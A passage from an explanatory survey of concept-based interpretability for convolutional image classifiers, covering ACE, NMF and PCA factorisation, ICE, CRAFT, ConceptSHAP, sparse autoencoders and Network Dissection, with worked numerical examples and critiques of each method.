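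Recognising a concept is of limited use if it does not help people predict what the network will do. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested this by having participants study a network's predictions with explanations and then guess its predictions for new images. A score of 1 means they guessed as well as people who had seen no explanations. ACE scored 1.15 for telling huskies from wolves, 1.05 for leaves and 0.78 for two species of fox. Grad-CAM, a type of saliency map, was more helpful on all three tasks, scoring 1.34, 1.10 and 0.90.

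### Do the concepts matter to the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts' importance on 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes. They divided each image into segments and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then removed concepts from the images in order of their TCAV scores. Without the top five concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. In the reverse experiment, adding only the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy.

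Judging by these numbers, the top concepts seem to carry much of the information the network uses. However, counting concepts ignores how much of the image each one covers. If the top five contain most of the van, removing them will damage the prediction however TCAV ranks them. Grobrügge and colleagues accounted for this by plotting accuracy against the share of pixels hidden. When they started with a fully masked image and revealed concepts in order of importance, ACE's order was hardly better than a random one. The comparison puts ACE at some disadvantage, because ACE ranks concepts once for the whole class, while the competing methods ranked them for each image.

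Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of its four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the classes, including "zebra", and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time (the paper gives 0.001%). For many classes, then, the network doesn't need the parts to be in their usual places.

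ACE also revealed associations that few users would have thought to test. For "carousel", the lights were more important than the seats. For "basketball", the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers attribute the basketball result to the training images, since 48 of the 50 they inspected showed a jersey. A TCAV user who had collected pictures of balls, hoops and courts would have missed the jerseys.

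### Grey backgrounds and altered sizes

A segment enlarged on a grey background looks unlike an ordinary photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues used a grey that Inception-V3 treats as zero, and the stitched images show that the network can often classify pieces on a blank background. But Fel and colleagues later warned that the grey fill could bias the explanations, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the criticism with examples of ACE's concepts for churches, garbage trucks and English springers.

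The grey background can also distort the TCAV scores. The concept set contains segments on grey, while the random sets contain whole photographs. A linear classifier can use the grey to separate them, so the CAV for "wheel" may point partly towards "object on a grey background". Using new random sets doesn't remove this error, because they also contain whole photographs.

In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) found scores that fit this explanation. They applied ACE to a network that recognises cracked concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Only cracks distinguish the two classes, so crack concepts should score close to 1. In three runs with different numbers of segments, about a fifth of ACE's concepts showed cracks. Most of these crack concepts scored close to 0, as if cracks made the network less likely to predict "cracked",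 and no concept scored above 0.61.

Their own method, SPACE, cuts the images into squares and repeats each square until it fills the input, so it doesn't need to add grey or enlarge the pieces. It treats the random images the same way. In both runs it found a single concept, cracks, with a score of 1.0. The methods also differ in how they select and cluster the pieces, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the grey. But poor clustering alone would not explain why groups of segments that do show cracks get scores near 0.

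Enlargement also causes a problem when size matters. In a metal part, a small hole may be normal and a larger one a defect, but ACE can scale both to the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged that their similarity measure works best for networks that are robust to changes in scale and proportions. A network trained on photographs of vans may be robust in this way, but this is less likely for one trained on images from a factory camera that always views a part from the same distance.

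In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) tested ACE on images whose important features they had chosen. In one dataset, class A contains the letter A, class B contains the letter B, and every image also contains a plus sign, which should be unimportant. They trained five types of network on six such datasets and two industrial ones, with 20 random seeds. In every experiment, their method's scores separated important from unimportant features better than ACE's did. This comparison assumes that the networks learned the intended features, which is plausible for the letters but less certain for the industrial images.

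### What the segments and the rules leave out

Ghorbani and colleagues concede that some of ACE's concepts are meaningless or incoherent. They blame errors in segmentation and clustering, and suggest that images with similar activations may not look similar to people. In their judgement, such concepts were rare and never among the top five in any of the 100 classes. Results on industrial images were worse. When Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran ACE on photographs of metal nuts with its original combination of segment sizes, they obtained about ten concepts per run, and only half showed something relevant to the class.

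ACE can also split one concept into several. In an example from the 2019 paper, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. The researchers left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them. Such duplicates take up places at the top of the user's list.

SLIC draws segment boundaries without using the network, so a segment may not match anything the network treats as a unit, as *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) notes. If the network responds to the edge where a tyre meets the road, SLIC may cut along that edge and separate the two sides. Each segment also belongs to only one cluster, so a blue logo cannot be an example of both "blue" and "logo".

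Some properties, such as the symmetry of a face or the number of wheels on a vehicle, cannot be cut out of an image as a segment. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE is limited to concepts that appear as groups of pixels and that more abstract ones may be difficult to extract.

ACE can also miss a concept because of its rules for discarding clusters. In the made-up police van example, a watermark appears in 10 of the 50 photographs and yields only 30 segments, so ACE would discard it before calculating its TCAV score, even if the network relied on it heavily in those 10 photographs. Fel and colleagues criticise the loss of information at this stage, and Grobrügge and colleagues add that ACE does not measure how much is lost. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the settings for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. That might keep the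 watermark from being discarded, but the user would have to choose the settings without knowing that it was there.

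## How do factorisation methods and sparse autoencoders find concepts?

Factorisation methods describe each image patch as a mixture of concepts, then rebuild the patch's activations from that mixture. The difference between the rebuilt and original activations shows how much the concepts leave out. ACE, by contrast, sorts image segments into groups and discards most of the groups, so its user cannot tell how much of the network's activations the remaining groups account for.

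### One equation, several methods

The starting point is a matrix A with one row per image patch and one column per channel. Each position in a convolutional layer's activation maps describes one part of the image, so it can serve as a patch. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a late VGG16 layer whose output measures 7 × 7 × 512. One image has 49 patches of 512 numbers each, so a hundred images give a matrix of 4,900 rows and 512 columns.

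Concept discovery then means finding two smaller matrices, U and W, such that A ≈ U·W. Each row of W is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. With ten concepts, U is 4,900 × 10 and W is 10 × 512.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the common discovery methods all minimise the sum of squared differences between A and U·W. This problem is known as dictionary learning, with W as the dictionary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) adopts the same view, in which the methods differ only in their constraints:

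| Method | Constraint | What it means for a patch |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | It belongs to exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The concepts are perpendicular and have length one | It can contain negative amounts of a concept |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U and W contain no negative numbers | Its concepts can only add up, never cancel |
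| Sparse autoencoder | A small neural network computes U, with few non-zero entries per row | It contains a few concepts from a long list |

A tiny example shows how much the constraint matters. Suppose four patches from rabbit photographs have these made-up activations in a layer with three channels:

| Patch | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
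| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns are the NMF solution, which a person can find by hand. Since contributions cannot cancel, a zero in A means that every concept in that patch has a zero in the same channel. Patch 1 therefore contains no concept that uses channel 3, and patch 2 contains none that uses channel 1. This suggests trying the two patches themselves as the concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Matching patch 3 in channel 1 then takes one unit of the first concept, and matching it in channel 3 takes one unit of the second. Together they give 1 + 1 = 2 in channel 2, which is correct. Patch 4 works out the same way, with two units of the first concept and one of the second. If patch 1 shows fur and patch 2 shows grass, the concepts are fur and grass.

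PCA (here without the usual mean subtraction) also reproduces this matrix exactly, but its concepts are (0.59, 0.51, 0.63) and (0.68, 0.10, −0.72). The first blends fur and grass. The second is roughly fur minus grass, and patch 2 contains −2.07 of it, a negative amount that is hard to show in a picture. K-means with two groups does worse still, because it puts patches 1 and 2 together for their low activations and the mixed patches 3 and 4 in the other group, so neither group's centre represents fur or grass.

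No small set of concepts reconstructs real activations exactly, so the algorithms search for a close approximation. NMF programs typically alternate between finding the best U for a fixed W and the best W for a fixed U until the error stops falling.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the second-to-last layer of three convolutional networks, using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. (These are presumably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class.) For ResNet50 they found:

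| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zeros in U | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

The researchers measured instability by extracting concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matching them and comparing their directions. A lower value means that the concepts from different subsets were more alike. The other two networks gave the same ranking on all three measures. The researchers recommend NMF as a compromise, which is reasonable, though K-means would be better for a user who mainly wants repeatable concepts. They also warn that PCA finds directions in which patches vary, so it can miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog.

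Even when the reconstruction error is above 0.5, the network may not need everything that the concepts leave out. Kůr and colleagues proved that the error in the class scores is at most *L* times the reconstruction error, where *L* is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a difference in activations. For one class score and a final linear layer, *L* is the length of the class's weight vector. The team measured both errors in ResNet50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The error in the scores was about a quarter of the limit for activations taken just before the final layer, and about a tenth for those taken after the last block of convolutions. Most of the lost activation lay in directions that barely affect the output.

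### ICE: from concepts back to a prediction

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, a method built on this idea. ICE passes whole photographs of a class through the network, so it needs no cut-out segments or grey backgrounds. It takes the last activation maps and stacks all positions of all photographs as the rows of A. After NMF, each column of U gives the amount of one concept at every position. Arranging these amounts back into a grid and enlarging it produces a heat map that shows where in the photograph the concept appears.

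In networks such as ResNet50, only two steps follow the last activation maps. The network averages each map over all positions and then multiplies the averages by the class's weights *w*. This makes the share of each concept in the score easy to compute:

score = mean(A)·*w* + *b* = mean(U)·(W·*w*) + mean(residual)·*w* + *b*

Here *b* is a constant and the residual is A − U·W. The product W·*w* gives each concept one weight, which is the same for every image.

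Suppose the four rabbit patches make up one image and the class weights are (3, 1, −1). Fur has the weight 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and grass has 1 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −2. The image contains on average 1 unit of fur and 0.75 of grass, so fur contributes 7 to the score and grass −1.5. Their sum, 5.5, equals the score the network computes from the averaged activations (2, 1.75, 2.25), apart from the constant. If the concepts come from an earlier layer, the steps from that layer to the score are not linear, so ICE has to average the gradients over many images, and the contributions become approximate.

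ICE is "invertible" because U·W can replace the original activations in the network. Zhang and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class, and compared the predictions before and after. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF was nearly as good, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying images from the rebuilt activations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% for PCA and NMF. The test was somewhat lenient because it considered only the top five classes as candidates.

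The ranking changed when people had to use the concepts. Zhang and colleagues showed 157 participants an image with one highlighted concept and asked which of five concepts from the same class it matched. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
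| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but better than clustering only with Inception-V3. Participants who saw PCA concepts for ResNet50 on ImageNet were right half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, yet both groups reported the same confidence (78%). Asking users whether an explanation makes sense to them is therefore a poor way to test it. The clustering in this study was K-means on activation maps, without ACE's segments, so the result is weak evidence about ACE.

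### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and importance

Fel and colleagues developed CRAFT two years after ICE. They criticised ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as separate concepts. The published procedure gives no obvious reason for this, because ICE stacks all positions in one matrix and factorises it without using the position each row came from. However, the activations may differ between positions.

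CRAFT collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because it aims to explain the network rather than the labels. It cuts out rectangular crops and enlarges them to the input size. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so these inputs are more familiar to them than segments on a grey background. The activations of each crop, averaged over all positions, form one row of A, and NMF then factorises A. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts *u* for which *u*·W is closest to the image's activations.

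**Splitting a concept.** Late layers give images of the same class similar activations, which helps the final layer separate the classes but can merge distinct concepts. If a user cannot make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer to split it into sub-concepts.

To test this step, the researchers asked 36 machine learning experts and 37 laypeople to pick out the crop that didn't belong in a set of five. The experts' accuracy was 70% for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance. The laypeople's accuracy rose from 61% to 67% (*p* = 0.043). In a second task, participants matched a crop to its sub-concept rather than the parent concept in about 75% of answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the crop came from the sub-concept, and members of a narrower group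 usually resemble each other more closely.

**Measuring importance.** The gradients that TCAV uses become noisier the further a layer is from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score. After many repetitions it computes the total Sobol index, a quantity from sensitivity analysis:

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(score | all random numbers except *m*ᵢ)] / Var(score)

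The numerator is the variance in the score due to concept *i* when all other concepts are held fixed, averaged over their values. In the rabbit image, the score is 7*m*₁ − 1.5*m*₂ plus a constant. Its variance is proportional to 7² + 1.5² = 51.25, so fur has an index of 49 / 51.25 = 0.96 and grass has one of 0.04. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show that grass lowers the score. It includes interactions between concepts. If the score were *m*₁ × *m*₂, each concept would have an index of 4/7, and the two would add up to more than one because each includes their interaction.

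On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index changed the network's output faster than removing them in order of TCAV score. Fel and colleagues proved in their later paper that several simpler measures, such as setting each concept to zero and recording the change, give the best possible order in the second-to-last layer. Sobol indices are therefore mainly useful for earlier layers.

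To show where a concept appears in a photograph, CRAFT computes how the concept's amount, *u*, changes with each pixel. It finds *u* by a search, so there is no formula to differentiate. But the resulting *u* satisfies known conditions for an optimum, and CRAFT applies the implicit function theorem to these conditions to get the rate at which *u* changes with the activations. An ordinary backward pass then carries this derivative back to the pixels. The result is a saliency map for one concept, called a concept attribution map.

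The CRAFT paper's opening example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50 classified as "shovel". CRAFT's maps highlight two concepts from shovel pictures, dirt and the ski pants people wear when clearing snow.

In the study where people guessed a network's predictions, CRAFT did better than ACE on all three tasks, scoring 1.53 for huskies and wolves, 1.15 for leaves and 0.87 for foxes. For huskies and wolves, participants guessed correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT was barely ahead of two simple saliency maps, which scored 1.13. For foxes, it made people guess slightly less accurately than they did without explanations, as nearly every other method did. Without the attribution maps, which show where each concept is, CRAFT scored 1.38, 1.12 and 0.88, so much of the gain on huskies and wolves came from those maps.

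### Completeness and shared credit

A list of important concepts can still omit something the network needs. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present. Each concept is present half of the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can predict the output no better than chance.

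Yeh and colleagues therefore measure completeness, the share of the network's accuracy that the concept scores alone can recover. For each patch they compute how closely its activations align with every concept and set low values to zero. A small additional network *g* then tries to turn these scores back into activations, which go through the original later layers. The completeness score is

η = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

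For example, if a network distinguishes 50 animals with 90% accuracy and chance is 2%, concepts that allow 68% accuracy have a completeness of (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.75.

The completeness score depends on information, so a high score does not show that the concepts are meaningful. With as many independent directions as channels and no threshold, the concept scores would determine the activations exactly, even if the directions were meaningless. To address this, Yeh and colleagues search for complete concepts that differ from one another and have a group of very similar patches near them. Kůr and colleagues also point out that the formula compares predictions with the correct labels, not with the network's own outputs.

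They tested the search on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Participants who saw the nearest patches for each discovered concept identified all five shapes, compared with averages of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for K-means and 3.0 for ACE. Only eight people judged each method, and clean shapes are easier than photographs. For photographs of 50 animal species, the researchers extracted 70 concepts from Inception-V3 and merged near-duplicates, leaving 53. Since the search covered all classes at once, it found shared concepts, such as a grass texture that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

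To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Their version, ConceptSHAP, adds the concepts one at a time, notes how much each raises completeness, and averages over all possible orders. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.5, a mane alone 0.3 and both together 0.9:

| Order | Gain from stripes | Gain from mane |
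|---|---|---|
| Stripes first | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mane first | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The averages add up to 0.9, and concepts that always make the same difference receive the same credit. In the odd-or-even example with two concepts, each concept has a value of zero alone but receives a credit of 0.5. A measure that tests concepts one at a time would give both zero credit.

The method MCD instead represents each concept by several directions and achieves completeness by putting everything that no concept covers into a remainder, so the contributions always add up to the exact class score. Grobrügge and colleagues use the same calculation in their method. Although the sum is exact, the concepts can be hard to understand. In their study, participants matched regions to MCD's concepts correctly only 31% of the time, less often than to ACE's. People found half of MCD's concepts recognisable,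 but could not tell the concepts within a class apart because they looked so alike.

In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) tested how much information simple concepts retain. They ran K-means on the activations of a frozen ResNet34, separately for each class, with five groups per class (ten for birds). They then classified new images only by counting how many positions fell into each class's groups. With the last block of layers, accuracy was 99.4% on handwritten digits (the same as the original network), 85.5% on ten kinds of everyday object and animal (originally 86.1%), and 75.2% on 200 bird species (originally 79.1%). Adding two earlier blocks made the concept maps more detailed but reduced accuracy on birds to 52.8%. Because the counting replaces the network's own final layer, the experiment shows that the groups contain the necessary information, but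 not whether the network uses it in this form.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far usually look for fewer concepts than the layer has channels. In superposition, a layer holds more patterns than it has units, so finding them all requires looking for more concepts than channels. In the earlier example of a layer with two units, dots produce the activations (3, 0), wheels (0, 3) and stripes (2, 2). NMF with two concepts would find dots and wheels, and describe stripes without any error as a mixture of them.

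A sparse autoencoder can have many more concepts than channels. It is a small neural network with two parts, trained on the activations of the network under study. The encoder computes the amounts *u* from a patch's activations *a*, usually by multiplying them by a matrix of weights and setting negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as *u*·W. In its basic form, training minimises

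‖*a* − *u*·W‖² + λ(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₖ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total amount of all concepts, so that most amounts become zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The rows of W must have a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the amounts tiny and the rows long. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest amounts for each patch.

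Suppose W has three rows, (1, 0) for dots, (0, 1) for wheels and (0.71, 0.71) for stripes. Two combinations rebuild the striped patch (2, 2) exactly: 2 units of dots plus 2 of wheels, with a penalty of 4λ, or 2.83 units of stripes, with a penalty of 2.83λ. The penalty therefore favours stripes. A trained encoder also computes the amounts for each new image in one step, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem.

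These methods have the drawback of being unstable, because many dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well. If we remove patches 1 and 2 from the rabbit example, only (2, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3) remain. Fur and grass still reconstruct them perfectly, but so do the two patches themselves when each serves as its own concept, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the two dictionaries. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF's solution is generally not unique and that the algorithm finds only a local optimum. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights and has far more dictionary rows to learn, so two training runs on the same images can return different concepts, and a concept such as "whiskers" may appear in one run but not in the next.

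*Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses this by requiring every row of W to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. This keeps the concepts inside the region where the data lie. With only the two mixed rabbit patches, the strict version of this rule allows one exact solution, the two patches themselves. The rule excludes fur because (2, 1, 0) is not a weighted average of the two patches. It therefore makes the answer repeatable, but the resulting concepts may not be the ones a person would pick out.

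Much of the evidence on sparse autoencoders comes from transformers rather than convolutional networks. The models tested in *Archetypal SAE* include the convolutional network ConvNeXt, alongside the transformers DINO, SigLIP and ViT. In 2026, Kůr and colleagues included a sparse autoencoder in an experiment on ResNet50, an ordinary convolutional network. Its concept contributions added up to the rebuilt class score, as they did for PCA, NMF and K-means, and the error stayed within its limit. These results check the arithmetic, and Kůr and colleagues say they do not establish whether a concept means anything to people. They also cite SAEBench, a set of tests on language models, where better scores on the usual technical measures did not always make an autoencoder more useful in practice. It is unclear whether the same holds for convolutional networks.

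### What the user still has to decide

None of these methods determines the number of concepts by itself. ICE's fidelity test can show how many are enough for a required accuracy, but fidelity keeps rising as concepts are added, so the test doesn't identify a best number. Grobrügge and colleagues call the usual numbers arbitrary, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. They instead use the average number of segments in an image. This gives a rule for choosing the number, but the network may not divide images as their segmentation model does. Yeh and colleagues start with too many concepts and remove any whose directions nearly coincide. For a sparse autoencoder, the user must choose the number of rows and the degree of sparsity.

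People also name the concepts, unless another model does. A row of W is a list of numbers, so the user looks at the patches that contain the most of it and guesses what they share. In the study by Grobrügge and colleagues, participants could recognise 67% of the concepts from the researchers' own method. The figure was 61% when counting only concepts that a participant described differently from the others on the same page, compared with 38% for both ACE and MCD. Yeh and colleagues suggest that when concepts are nearly complete but nobody can name them, the network may be basing its decisions on something that is hard to explain to people.

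## How is a single unit given a name?

*Network Dissection* names a unit by comparing the parts of images where the unit is most active with parts that people have labelled. If a unit's strongest activations fall mostly on lamps, for example, its name is "lamp". The names come from a fixed list, so a program can label every unit in a layer without a person interpreting it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method to measure how many units match a human concept and to compare networks by that number.

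### The labelled images

The labels come from Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues put together from five existing collections. They added colour labels with a program that gives each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Label type | Average images per label | Number of labels | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Colour-naming program |
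| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left", and kept only labels that appeared in at least ten images.

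The label counts in the table add up to 1,376, but the paper reports 1,197 segmentation tasks. Conference slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also give 1,197 concepts, in 63,305 images. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) repeats the total and the counts per type, but also reports that 682 concepts have pixel labels, which excludes scenes and textures. The table has 861 labels of the four remaining types, 179 more than *Net2Vec* reports. The gap between 1,376 and 1,197 is also 179. A likely explanation is that some words occur under more than one type, for example as both an object and a part, and are counted only once in the total. None of these sources confirms this, but 1,197 is the better figure for the number of distinct concepts.

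### From an activation map to a name

Every Broden image passes through the network once, and the program records each unit's activation map. The method needs no backward pass or training.

Each unit then gets its own threshold, because some units produce much larger activations than others. The threshold is the value that the unit's activations exceed at 0.5% of all positions in all images. In a layer with 14 × 14 maps, a unit has 196 activations per image and about 12.4 million over all of Broden, so about 62,000 of them lie above the threshold.

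A 14 × 14 map is too coarse to compare with labels drawn on a 224 × 224 image. The program therefore enlarges the map to the size of the image, interpolating the values between the original positions. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's mask.

The last step compares this mask with the mask of every concept by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both masks, summed over images) / (pixels in at least one mask, summed over images)

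Here is an example with made-up numbers for one unit and the concept "wheel":

| Image | Wheel pixels | Unit's pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from the side | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Car from the front | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cat | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 50 | 40 | 20 | 70 |

The IoU is 20 / 70 = 0.29. The score is lower because the unit misses the wheels in the second image and responds to the cat in the third. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same type, in this case a part. Without this rule, a response to a wheel in an image that nobody had labelled for parts would count as an error.

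Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit is named after the one with the highest IoU. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network with five such layers, 81 of the 256 units were object detectors. They covered only 40 different objects because several units can have the same name. For instance, units 144 and 200 were both named "mountain", with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts its units detect, which they call the number of unique detectors.

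### Comparing layers and networks

The early layers of AlexNet contained mostly colour and texture detectors, while object and part detectors were more common in the last layer. The detectors also depended on the training task. Networks trained to recognise places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour images as input.

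A longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), ranks five architectures by their number of unique detectors, with ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When the researchers divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. The most interpretable network therefore depends on whether the user cares about the variety of named units or the chance that a given unit has a name.

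Further training can also change a unit's name. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it to recognise places. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Many of the old and new concepts looked alike in colour, texture or shape, so a unit may have kept responding to something simpler than either concept.

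### Do people agree with the names?

Bau and colleagues tested the names on an AlexNet trained to recognise places. For each unit, they showed online workers 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of these regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had viewed the same kind of images in an earlier study. The test covered only units for which workers had accepted the human description.

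| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, the automatic names were usually acceptable but clearly worse than the human ones. Most names in the first layer were wrong, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden's limited choice of colours and textures. Zhou and colleagues report that workers accepted 75% of the names for object units at conv5 but only 39% for texture units.

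The 71% applies to only part of the layer, because the test left out the 62 conv5 units for which people had no accepted description. Some disagreements are about how to describe a pattern rather than what it looks like. For example, people wrote "windows" for a unit that the program labelled "chequered", and "horizontal lines" for one it labelled "crosswalk".

### Is a unit better than a random direction?

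Earlier researchers reported that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If almost any direction in activation space matched some concept, naming units would reveal little about how the network organises what it has learned.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's conv5. After a random rotation, each new axis is a mixture of all 256 units. In the earlier two-unit example, where dots gave (3, 0) and wheels gave (0, 3), a 45-degree rotation would give both patterns the value 2.12 on the first new axis, so that value would no longer distinguish them. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and compute the same class scores.

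The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Single units therefore match human concepts far more often than random directions do. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and found a large drop in both. They also retrained the later layers of a network on rotated activations, and it reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a network retrained without the rotation. A network can thus be almost as accurate with far fewer units that people can name.

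The experiment compares units only with random directions, so it does not show that units are better than directions chosen to match a concept, such as CAVs, or than directions found by factorisation.

The result also depends on the network's design. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, rotated the activations of three networks trained on ImageNet. The number of units that matched a concept fell in an ordinary ResNet-50, as in AlexNet. It stayed the same in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function there.

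ReLU sets negative numbers to zero for each unit separately, so applying it before or after a rotation generally gives different results. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the only invertible linear changes that give the same result before or after ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers. ReLU therefore distinguishes the units' own axes from other directions, and nothing else in that step does so. The two networks without ReLU also had far fewer matching units to begin with, so users have less reason to name single units where ReLU is absent.

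### How much overlap is enough?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) doubts that these results justify calling a unit a representation of a concept. He points out that Bau and colleagues do not explain why they chose a threshold of 0.04, and that even their best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection by noting that other thresholds change how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank. This supports their comparison between networks, but does not show that a unit with an IoU of 0.05 should be named after a concept.

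If the unit's mask and the concept's mask are the same size, an IoU of 0.3 means that 46% of each lies inside the other, while the threshold of 0.04 means that less than 8% does. Two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of all pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025 by chance, so the threshold is 16 times higher. A unit just above the threshold is therefore related to its concept, but more than nine tenths of its active area may lie outside the concept's mask.

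The method also keeps some scores low. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, however large the concept is. The eleven colours together cover every pixel, so on average each covers 9.1%. Even if a unit responded only to a colour of that size, its IoU could not exceed 0.5 / 9.1 = 0.055. For a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit could reach an IoU of 0.04. A low IoU can therefore mean that the unit responds to the wrong things, or that it responds to the right concept but in only a small part of the area the concept covers.

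Freiesleben also notes that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet, while as many as 37 units match "airplane". A match does not show that the network uses the unit to recognise airplanes, so researchers test this by removing units.

If a unit responds to something that Broden lacks, the program either leaves the unit unnamed or picks the nearest available word. Reporting only the best match for each unit can also leave out other things the unit responds to. Unit 225 in one GoogLeNet layer, for example, responded to both horses and dogs, and unit 759 to both white ellipsoids and jets.

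### Combining units or combining words

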